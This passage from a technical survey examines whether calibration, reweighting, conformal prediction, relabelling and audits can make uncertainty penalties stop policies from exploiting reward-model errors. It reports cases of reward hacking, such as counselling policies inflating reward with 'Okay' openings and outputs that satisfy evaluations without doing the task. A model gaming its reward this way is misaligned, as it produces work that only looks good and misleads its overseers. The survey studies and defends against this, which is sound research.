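Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021) reported in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* that recalibrating the surrogate model made Bayesian optimization 5 to 50% faster. At each step, they left out one evaluated point at a time, predicted it from the others, and used the errors to adjust the surrogate's standard deviations.

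A function of one variable, whose lowest point is near 0.8, illustrates the benefit of recalibration. An overconfident Gaussian process started from three points that missed this region. Because its intervals were too narrow, the search did not explore there and stayed at a worse minimum near 0.2. In the recalibrated version, the narrow intervals were detected and widened around step 12, and the search immediately found the true minimum. When the starting points were already near the minimum, both versions performed about equally well.

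Foldager and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to small samples. With N independent points, the measured share C(p) has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), or 16 percentage points for N = 10 and p = 0.5. Even a perfect surrogate has an average measured calibration error of 1/(6N), or 0.017 for N = 10, which equals the real error of their Gaussian processes after optimization. Recalibrating on so few points can easily adjust the intervals in the wrong direction. The problem is worse when an optimizer chooses the points, because they aren't independent.

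This could explain why recalibration made some surrogates' calibration worse on the tuning problems. It can't fully explain why recalibration didn't lower regret overall, because in the first version of the study regret didn't fall on the test functions even though calibration improved for all four types of surrogate. The example with the narrow intervals suggests another reason. Recalibration helps a great deal when overconfidence keeps the search away from the optimum, but such cases may be too rare to affect the average over a thousand runs.

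*Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2024), the published version of Deshpande and Kuleshov's study, again reports better optima in fewer steps. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) follows their procedure and reports that online recalibration either found a lower minimum or reached the same one in fewer steps.

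The two sides also measured calibration on different inputs. Foldager and colleagues used random inputs, whereas Deshpande and Kuleshov used the inputs the optimizer had chosen, just before updating the surrogate with the results. Calibration on the chosen inputs could affect optimization even if calibration on random inputs doesn't predict how well optimization goes. In line with this, *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* reports that calibrating a surrogate where it predicts the best results made its predictions there more reliable and improved the optimization.

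## Can recalibration or a stronger kind of calibration close the gap?

Recalibration and stronger forms of calibration can only partly close the gap. The stronger forms can do more than rescale u, but they need labels for outputs like those the optimized policy produces, and such labels are scarce before optimization. The most direct remedy is to label the policy's own outputs and retrain the reward model. This helps considerably, but policies trained on the new reward model have then exploited new errors.

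### Rescaling u on held-out data

Recalibrating u with an increasing function preserves the ranking of outputs by u, so it can only correct the scale. That is enough for model B in the constructed population. Among 10,000 labelled outputs from π0, about ten would be exploits, and a recalibration function could map u = 0.05 to 0.5 and u = 2 to 8. The penalty at λ = 1 would then take 8 points off each exploit, with no need to find λ = 4 by trial and error. For model A, recalibration raises u from 0.50 to 0.56 on every output, including the exploits, so best-of-n returns the same outputs as before.

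### Reweighting toward the optimized policy

A developer could instead give each held-out label the weight w = π/π0, so that the weighted average describes the outputs of the optimized policy. No new labels are necessary, but a few heavily weighted outputs then determine most of the result. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw².

It equals the number of labels N if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single label has all the weight. The average of w over π0 is 1, so for large N the formula becomes N divided by the average of w², as *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains. For best-of-n with individually unlikely outputs, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), as derived earlier for the mean-square bound. Hence

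effective sample size ≈ N(2n − 1)/n²,

or roughly 2N/n. The last column of the table gives the standard error of a measured coverage near 90%.

| n | Effective sample size from 10,000 labels | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,900 | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 199 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.7 points |
| 10,000 | 2 | 21 points |

At n = 1,000, running best-of-n 20 times and labelling the 20 chosen outputs would be about as informative as reweighting all 10,000 old labels.

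Reinforcement learning can shrink the effective number of labels even faster. *Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average of w² is exp(1/τ²), so 10,000 labels give an effective sample size of 183 at τ = 0.5 and about one at τ = 1/3. The KL divergence in the second case is 4.5, while some of the training runs described below exceed 200.

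Reweighting can still reveal a large failure. With about ten exploits among 10,000 labels, it would estimate the share of exploits under best-of-1,000 at 63%, give or take 20 points, which is enough to reject model A. But reweighting can't reveal anything that is missing from the sample. The second kind of exploit, which makes up one output in 100,000, has a 90% chance of being absent from 10,000 labels.

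Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used such weights to retrain the reward model. The weight for a comparison is the product of the two responses' ratios, so the factor by which weighting shrinks the effective sample is squared. At n = 100, weighting would reduce 10,000 comparisons to an effective sample of about four. To avoid this, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007.

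The method still raised the win rate of a small summarization model from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. But the method also changed the KL penalty, measuring it from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a test with one run per variant, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The new penalty therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain in this test.

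### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a fairness condition for predicted probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan. A predictor is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within each group, the cases with predicted value v have an actual average within α of v, apart from a small share of exceptions. Any predictor can be adjusted to meet this condition without becoming less accurate overall.

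The same idea applies to u if we require the average of u² to match the average squared error within each group. In the constructed population, the two groups are ordinary outputs and exploits. Model A's u of 0.5 is right for the ordinary outputs but not for the exploits, whose error is 8. Calibration within both groups requires u to be 0.5 on ordinary outputs and 8 on exploits. At λ = 1, an exploit then has a penalized score of −3, and the average true reward of best-of-1,000 is 3.2 instead of −0.7. The AUROC for flagging exploits rises from 0.50 to 1.00, which no increasing function of Model A's u could achieve.

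If u is calibrated within each group, it must differ between groups whose typical errors differ. In the earlier example with long and short answers, this would replace the constant 50% forecast with forecasts of 90% and 10%. Finer groups separate the outputs further. With one output per group, u would equal |e| everywhere, but this would require a label for every output. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions.

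Their guarantee therefore covers only groups in a chosen collection, and only those above a minimum size. Nobody has to list the groups by hand, because the collection can include, for example, every group that a small decision tree can pick out. But if no group in the collection picks out the second kind of exploit, these exploits count as ordinary outputs and raise that group's average squared error from 0.2500 to only 0.2506. The group still passes, the exploits keep their u of 0.5, and strong enough optimization still finds them. Even if someone described these exploits, finding 100 examples for calibration would require labeling about ten million random outputs.

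Bands of predicted reward are an obvious choice of groups. For unpenalized best-of-n, w depends only on r̂, so a u calibrated within every narrow band is also calibrated on average over the chosen outputs, for any n. In the constructed population, calibrating within bands would catch both kinds of exploit, because almost nothing else scores near 5. But a real reward model also gives high scores to good outputs, and calibration within a band wouldn't separate them from the exploits.

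Once a developer knows that a group is overrated, correcting r̂ directly may be simpler. Subtracting 8 from the exploits' scores makes them accurate, so no penalty is needed.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that pick the better of two answers. It defines groups by attributes or combinations of attributes, and it too bounds only the biases detectable through those groups.

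### Recalibrating after every output

Online recalibration doesn't assume a fixed data distribution. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* describes a version in which a model predicts a distribution for each outcome, and a recalibrator adjusts that distribution, then updates itself once the true outcome is known. Roughly, if 30% of past outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantile, the recalibrator learns to treat that point as the 30% quantile. It also randomizes its forecasts slightly, so that an opponent can't always pick the outcome that makes them wrong.

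Even if an adversary chooses the data, 80% intervals are guaranteed to contain the outcome 80% of the time in the long run, up to a chosen tolerance. The adjusted forecasts are also at most slightly worse than the originals on a standard score that combines calibration and sharpness.

Bayesian optimization is a natural test because the optimizer keeps changing which inputs the model has to make predictions on. The results below are averages of five runs with standard errors, and lower is better.

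| Test function | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ackley, 2 inputs | 9.9 ± 3.5 | 8.3 ± 3.4 |
| Six-hump camel, 2 inputs | −0.38 ± 0.15 | −1.03 ± 0.002 |
| Ackley, 10 inputs | 14.6 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 2.3 |
| Alpine, 10 inputs | 13.9 ± 1.8 | 12.2 ± 1.6 |

Only the improvement on the six-hump function is clearly larger than the noise, and Foldager and colleagues found no overall benefit from recalibration in a much larger study.

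A more basic problem for a penalty is that, at any given step, online recalibration makes the same adjustment to every candidate. Suppose someone applies it to model A while best-of-1,000 chooses the outputs. The true reward would often be 8 points below the prediction, so the recalibrator would widen its intervals until they had the right coverage on the chosen outputs, which held-out recalibration can't do. But candidates that had equal uncertainty before would still have equal uncertainty, so best-of-1,000 would return exploits as often as before.

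The method also needs a true label after every step. One of the reinforcement learning runs described below produced 512 responses at each of 200 steps, or about 100,000 in total. A developer with a true label for each response could train on the labels directly, without a reward model.

### Conformal prediction when the model chooses

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build intervals with guaranteed coverage, however inaccurate the model is. Suppose we have 99 held-out outputs, and q is the 90th smallest value of |e| among them. If the next output comes from the same distribution, its |e| is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 outputs. The interval r̂ ± q therefore contains r* at least 90% of the time.

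This reasoning fails if the model helps choose the next output. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, restored the guarantee for a single round of such choices. The simplest version sets aside calibration data and weights each calibration error in proportion to w. If there are too few labels to set any aside, the weights must also account for how the model's choices would have changed with slightly different training data.

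The new output also has a weight, and its error is unknown. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% interval has to be infinite. An output at the very top of best-of-1,000 has a weight w of nearly 1,000. The weights of 5,000 calibration labels add up to about 5,000, so the new output's share is 1,000/6,000, or 17%. A finite interval would require about 9,000 labels.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design, choosing proteins with probability proportional to exp(prediction/τ), the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With 96 to 384 labelled fluorescent proteins, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But the intervals widened as optimization grew stronger, and with few labels many covered the whole range of possible brightness. In a second test, on virus proteins with 10,000 calibration labels, coverage was again about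 90%, but at the strongest optimization setting more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals.

Such intervals can help a developer decide how hard to optimize. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising as τ fell. Below τ = 0.5, however, the designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of a natural protein, so stronger optimization no longer helped.

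The guarantee is still an average over the chosen outputs. Under best-of-10 in the constructed population, only 1% of the chosen outputs are exploits, so 90% intervals could miss every exploit without violating the guarantee.

Repeated rounds are harder because each policy depends on the data that earlier policies collected. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved that conformal guarantees can cover this case too. The most general version requires far too much computation to be practical, but they derived practical methods for some repeated shifts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses similar weights to restrict the policy instead of only describing its risk. However, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that *Conformal Policy Control* gives no theoretical account of how its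 approximate weights relate to the exact ones.

### New labels and retraining

Labels on the current policy's outputs come from the right distribution, so they need no reweighting. In the constructed population with both kinds of exploit, 100 labels on the choices of best-of-1,000 would include about 63 exploits. Suppose retraining then corrects the scores of the first kind, which was common under the old policy. A more strongly optimized policy will favour the errors that remain, here the second kind, as happened under model B's penalty. Retraining can also introduce errors that the old reward model didn't have.

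In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of relabelling and retraining, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. In each round, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained a new reward model on the labels. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

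Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it meant more data. But training on only the newest labels also did much better than the first round did with the same number of labels, so it also matters which outputs are labeled. Restarting the policy from π0 in every round was safest, because policies that continued from a badly overoptimized predecessor usually failed to recover.

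In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) targeted known exploits. They trained a policy to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The predicted reward kept rising, while the score on an external benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

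They then added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000, each marking a response with a known exploit as worse than one without. The retrained reward model had almost the same test accuracy as the original, 78.61% compared with 78.48%. A new policy again improved on the benchmark and then got worse, and most of its exploits were different from the earlier ones. However, this was a weaker remedy than true relabelling, because a language model and the old reward model decided which responses were better, and errors they shared could remain.

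Their own method adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model checks 32 of the policy's responses for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one rule at a time, and a response loses 0.5 points for each rule it breaks. Late in training, the benchmark score averaged 3.84 with this method and 3.39 with the reward model alone. In effect, the method defines new groups, but only after the policy has started producing them.

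Adversarial training tries to find the reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. Bukharin and colleagues used an adversarial policy to search for responses on which two reward models disagree. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected responses, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Reinforcement learning with the retrained reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual, and took about three times as much compute. Exploits may still remain, because the search misses any response that both reward models overrate.

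*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to π0, and that a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no significant further gain.

Labels on known exploits may also offer some protection against new ones, because the two may have something in common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize exploits from a reward model's internal features. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

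Researchers could also use fresh labels to check calibration as the policy changes, but this seems rare. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which uses a judge's calibrated probabilities as rewards, cites eight earlier works that trained on such probabilities. None of them measured calibration on the policy's own outputs during training.

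## Which metrics would predict whether a penalty protects?

The most reliable way to predict whether a penalty protects is to optimize a policy against r̂ − λu, label a sample of its outputs, and estimate how much exploitation remains and how much quality is lost to the penalty's caution. Among metrics that take less work, the best is probably how well u separates overrated outputs from good ones among the highest-scoring responses to the same prompt. Held-out calibration error is a poor guide. These judgments rest mostly on derivation, because no published study appears to have compared how well such metrics predict protection in language-model training.

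### Seven metrics compared

A metric is useful to the extent that it estimates both how much overrating remains on the optimized policy's outputs after the penalty λu is subtracted and how much the penalty discourages good outputs.

| Metric | What it measures | What it misses | Outputs to label | Basis for the judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out calibration error | Whether u has the right scale on average | Rare exploits, and whether u ranks outputs | Random outputs of π0 | Derivation, plus an experiment on preference probabilities |
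| Held-out Spearman or AUROC | Whether u is higher on larger errors | Rare exploits, the sign of the error, the scale of u | Random outputs of π0 | Derivation, plus the replay test on simulated robots |
| Risk–coverage area | How large the errors are where u is low | Rare exploits, the sign of the error | Random outputs of π0 | Derivation |
| Ranking within a prompt | Whether u can change which response wins | Exploits too rare to be among the labelled responses | Several responses per prompt | Derivation, plus experiments on scores but not on u |
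| Ranking among top-scored outputs | Whether u separates exploits from good outputs with similar scores | Whether λu is large enough, and exploits that come to the top only under the penalty | The highest-scoring of many samples | Derivation |
| One-sided coverage on optimized outputs | How often λu is at least as large as e | How far λu falls short, the cost of caution | Outputs of the penalized policy | Derivation |
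| Residual exploitation at several optimization strengths | How far λu falls short, and from what strength | The cost of caution, and anything beyond the strongest setting | Outputs of the penalized policy at each strength | Derivation |

The constructed population shows how much these metrics can conflict. Suppose best-of-1,000 picks outputs by r̂ − λu with λ = 4, first with model A's constant u and then with model B's badly calibrated u. An error counts as large if it exceeds 1 in either direction, and the loss from caution is measured against the highest-scoring ordinary output.

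| Metric | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out coverage of 95% intervals | 94.9% | 15.5% |
| Held-out AUROC for large errors | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Risk–coverage area, with \|e\| as the loss | 0.407 | 0.399 |
| AUROC for large errors among the top 1% by r̂ | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Chosen outputs with e ≤ λu | 37% | 66% |
| Residual exploitation | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| Cost of caution | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| True reward of the chosen output | −0.7 | 3.2 |

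Coverage ranks the wrong model higher. The held-out AUROC and the risk–coverage area rank the models correctly, but the margins are too small for any realistic test to detect. Restricting the AUROC to the top 1% of outputs by predicted reward makes the difference clear, because exploits make up a tenth of those outputs instead of a thousandth.

One-sided coverage also ranks the models correctly, but it makes model B look less protective than it is. Model B's penalty is too small on a third of the chosen outputs, but the average shortfall on those outputs is only about 0.3. Model A's penalty is too small by 6 on every exploit.

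Researchers often report a single point on the risk–coverage curve instead of the whole curve. Pan and colleagues give the average error on the half of the held-out outputs with the lowest uncertainty, which their method lowered from 0.052 to 0.016 in one comparison. That is a real improvement in ranking ordinary outputs, but an exploit that π0 produces once in a thousand tries makes up at most 0.2% of that half, so the average would be much the same whether or not u was high on it.

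Measuring ranking among top-scored outputs can also miss exploits that the penalty fails to stop. If the population also contains the second kind of exploit, whose u is as low as an ordinary output's, the top 1% by r̂ holds a hundred exploits of the first kind for each one of the second. The AUROC stays close to 0.85, but under strong optimization the penalized policy returns mostly the second kind. Ranking the candidates by r̂ − λu before labelling the top ones would reveal this problem.

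### How pooled numbers mislead

The GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested in March 2026 had a correlation with the reference labels of 0.47 overall but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts, which don't help best-of-n, accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

Under simple assumptions, best-of-n achieves a share of the possible gain over random choice equal to the within-prompt correlation. Suppose scores and true qualities both follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, have a correlation of ρ and are never tied. The expected quality of a response is then ρ times its score. On average, the highest score among n responses equals the highest quality among them, so choosing by score achieves a share ρ of the possible gain. This would predict 27% for the GPT-5 judge, which achieved 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly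 to tied scores.

A second test used five judges on about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation is close to the share achieved for all five judges, whereas the overall correlation overestimates it every time. However, the overall correlation ranks the judges correctly, while the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. So a pooled metric can badly overstate how well a judge will choose and still be good enough for comparing judges, though five judges are too few to be sure.

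The choice of test responses can inflate a metric even more. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad response per prompt, the GPT-5 judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the gain rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

Landesberg also recalibrated the judges' scores with a function that never decreases. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the gain fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The earlier proof about increasing functions predicts this result.

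In another test, the judge gave a 95% interval with each score. The intervals contained the reference label only 74% of the time, but their width had a correlation of 0.26 with how much the prompt would gain from a perfect choice, compared with 0.01 for the gap between the two highest scores. Interval width therefore helped indicate which prompts to send to a better judge, even though the intervals were poorly calibrated. The test didn't examine whether width could identify the overrated response within a prompt, which a penalty needs.

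AUROC has the same weakness. In the earlier example with long and short answers, a forecast based only on length has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each group. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found a milder version with real data. They asked language models to examine 5,021 examples from six datasets and flag reward hacking, meaning outputs that satisfy an evaluation without doing the intended task. A detector can raise its pooled AUROC by telling easy positives in one dataset from easy negatives in another.

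The best detector had an AUROC of 0.962 when the datasets were pooled and averaged 0.943 within datasets. On the two datasets with long tool-use transcripts, it reached only 0.878. But pooling lowered the weakest detector's AUROC, from 0.857 within datasets to 0.817.

Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small detector on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. On average, AUROC improved from 0.859 to 0.895 and expected calibration error fell from 0.213 to 0.192. But the Brier score worsened from 0.180 to 0.190, and the average negative log-likelihood, which rises sharply with confident mistakes, went from 0.550 to 1.373. A few confident mistakes can get worse while ranking and average calibration improve. A policy would exploit those mistakes if a penalty relied on such a detector.

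### Which metrics predicted the optimized policy

The most relevant experiment tested metrics of r̂, not of u. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. They optimized a policy against each reward model using both best-of-1,280 sampling and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The outcome was the gain in gold reward as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

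They then calculated how well each metric predicted this outcome across the pairs:

| Metric on held-out responses | Spearman correlation with outcome, best-of-1,280 | Spearman correlation with outcome, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation within prompts, five responses | 0.66 | 0.68 |
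| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Calibration error was nearly useless for predicting the results of optimization. One likely reason is that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 3 changes its preference probabilities, and so its calibration, but not which response best-of-n chooses. This experiment is the best direct evidence against using average calibration to make such predictions, but it tested the calibration of preference probabilities, and none of the policies used an uncertainty penalty. The ten reward models also started from the same language model, so the experiment couldn't detect errors they all shared.

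Even the better metrics left much unexplained. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges with comparable accuracy on standard benchmarks each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

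The results also depended on which responses Wen and colleagues used for testing. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared mid-ranked responses with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which optimized harder, comparing the best responses with mid-ranked ones worked better. This fits the argument for testing u near the top of the range, although the ranks came from the gold reward, not r̂. Using test responses from the model to be optimized, instead of from other language models, did not consistently help.

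Results seem easier to predict for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted best-of-n results. Reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues explain part of the difference in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, each output has its own parameter, which grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The parameter for an exploit with probability 0.001 and a score 5 above average initially grows at a rate of 0.005. For an output with probability 0.1 and a score 1 above average, the initial rate is 0.1, twenty times as fast. A short training run may therefore not reach an exploit that best-of-1,000 returns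 most of the time.

They prove that errors on an output barely change the trained policy if the output is improbable enough, but this probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. Underrating a common but mediocre output can even help, because the low score keeps the policy from settling on it. They used this theory to weight each ranking mistake by the harm it would do. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

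Most research on u evaluates either the uncertainty estimates or the results after optimization, but not both. *RewardUQ*, which leaves out optimization, reports that most earlier studies used a single uncertainty method, and that those comparing several looked only at the results after optimization. Wen and colleagues relate metrics to optimized policies, but don't include u. Lu and colleagues evaluated both the estimates and the results, but only in simulated robots, where rank correlation didn't determine which penalty worked best.

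### An audit in six steps

A developer who wants to know whether a particular penalty works can measure both terms as follows.

1. Optimize against r̂ − λu at several strengths, for example with best-of-n at n = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, or with reinforcement learning at several KL weights.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs from each resulting policy, on prompts that played no part in training.
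3. Label these outputs with a verifier, or with people who can't see r̂ or u and whose judgments didn't help train the reward model.
4. Calculate e − λu for each output and average it, both as it stands and counting only positive values. Do the same for λu − e on a separate set of good outputs.
5. Change λ and repeat the earlier steps, since each λ leads to a different policy. Include λ = 0 and a version with u shuffled among the responses to each prompt.
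6. Repeat everything with a new policy, such as one from another starting model or random seed.

In the second step, it matters that outputs are sampled at random rather than labelled only if they look suspicious. When Landesberg gave priority to prompts on which the judge's top scores were close, the variance of the estimate was 1.2 to 2 times as high as with random labelling.

The labels also have to be on the same scale as r̂, but comparisons don't determine the zero point. Suppose r̂ is too high by b on every response to a prompt. The average of e − λu over the policy's outputs then rises by b, and the cost of caution falls by b. Both figures are wrong, but their sum, which bounds the loss in true reward, is still correct. The errors may not cancel if only the positive part of e − λu is averaged, so the fourth step also keeps the plain average.

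If a developer chooses the good outputs by taking the best-labelled responses from a large sample, some will be there because their labels are too high. Those labels make e look smaller and caution look more harmful than it is. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the remedy is to choose the outputs with one set of labels and measure them with another.

Step four can also help identify the cause of a failure. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting disagreement against error and examining the outputs with low disagreement and large errors, which is where errors shared by the evaluators appear. If most of the remaining exploitation is among these outputs, raising λ will mainly increase the losses from caution.

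### How many labels it takes

The audit needs far fewer labels than a random test because it uses the reward model to select which outputs to label. The table gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of including at least one exploit in the constructed population with model A, whose penalty removes no exploits.

| Outputs to label | Share that are exploits | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
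| Random outputs of π0 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 300 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 30 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 3 |

Every row uses about 3,000 draws from π0. With best-of-1,000, the reward model scores all of them, and only the three with the highest scores need labels.

Measuring the size of the problem takes more labels. With λ = 4, model A's residual exploitation under best-of-1,000 is 3.8, and 100 labels would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.3. Showing that a penalty works takes even more labels. If 300 labeled outputs contain no exploit, the developer can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 1% of what the policy returns. Testing every combination of four strengths and three values of λ this way takes 3,600 labels, slightly more than the random test needs to find one exploit.

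The number of labels needed to find an exploit depends on optimization strength. The second kind of exploit makes up one output in 100,000. Once model B's penalty has removed the first kind, the second accounts for 1% of best-of-1,000 outputs, and finding one takes 300 labels. With best-of-100,000, it takes three. A random test would need about 300,000.

### When the reference is wrong

The audit treats its labels as the true reward, but labels have errors too. If a label's error is η, the measured error is e − η. Afrin and Shihab show that if η is independent of the reward models' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the variance of every model's measured error and to the covariance of every pair. Label error therefore looks exactly like an error all the models share, and it leaves their disagreement unchanged. In a simulation where the ensemble mean's error had a true variance of 0.625,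 the variance measured against labels with τ² = 1 was 1.63.

Noise similarly inflates the measured residual exploitation, because counting only positive values makes random errors look like failures. If a penalty cancelled every error exactly, e − λu would always be zero, but normally distributed label noise with standard deviation 1 would still produce a measured residual exploitation of 0.40. The plain average of e − λu would stay near zero, because positive and negative noise cancel.

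A second reference can correct for this. Afrin and Shihab multiply the two measured errors instead of squaring one of them, so independent noise averages out. In the same simulation, the estimate stayed at 0.62 regardless of the noise.

The same idea gives a range for residual exploitation. We can use the first reference only to pick the outputs on which e − λu seems positive, and the second to measure e − λu on them, counting all other outputs as zero. On average, this estimate can't be too high, because the second reference's noise didn't affect the choice of outputs, and the one-reference estimate can't be too low. In the example of the perfect penalty, the range would be 0 to 0.40.

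All of this requires references that are independent of each other and of the reward model. In general, for centred errors,

average product of measured errors = Var(e) − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

The last term makes the reward model look worse than it is if the two references share errors with each other, but the middle terms make it look better if the references share errors with the reward model, which is more dangerous. For example, if both references overrate an exploit by 4 and the reward model overrates it by 8, the reward model's error appears to be 4 against either reference. Because the references agree, this wrong figure looks reliable.

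Afrin and Shihab suggest combining references that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a learned judge. When they compared two learned reward models from different families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two models was therefore a poor reference on open-ended prompts, and it was impossible to tell which from the scores.

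They also tried to turn such measurements into a guarantee. Their certificate is an upper bound on how much best-of-K can overrate its choice, apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt. It starts from m pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt. For each pair, they take the difference between the two responses' measured errors, once with each reference, and multiply the two differences. Half the average product estimates the variance of the error. To allow for chance, they then add

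C₁C₂ · √(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where δ is the permitted failure probability and C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences. With scores between 0 and 1, both are 2.

For 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, the added term is 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. The certificate was therefore valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of judges, rules and K tested. Shrinking the added term to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. The number is this large largely because the formula uses only the range of the scores, so a bound that also used their observed variance would probably need fewer pairs.

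### Auditing the next policy

The certificate assumes that the responses come from the same distribution as the labelled pairs, so more labels wouldn't extend it to a newly trained policy. Afrin and Shihab prove a version for searches that react to earlier scores, but it requires the errors to stay centred and bounded in the same way at every step. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition.

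An audit likewise covers only one reward model, one u, one λ, one optimization method and one range of strengths. Shang and colleagues show that changing the starting policy or the training algorithm can change which errors matter. Retraining the reward model can also introduce new errors, so any of these changes calls for a new audit.

Auditing at a higher strength than the developer plans to use provides some margin. As long as exploits are rare, their share under best-of-n grows roughly in proportion to n. At best-of-1,000 with model B's penalty, the second kind of exploit makes up 1% of outputs, so a developer who audits at that strength and labels 30 outputs would probably miss it. At best-of-10,000 its share is 9.5%, and 30 labeled outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one.
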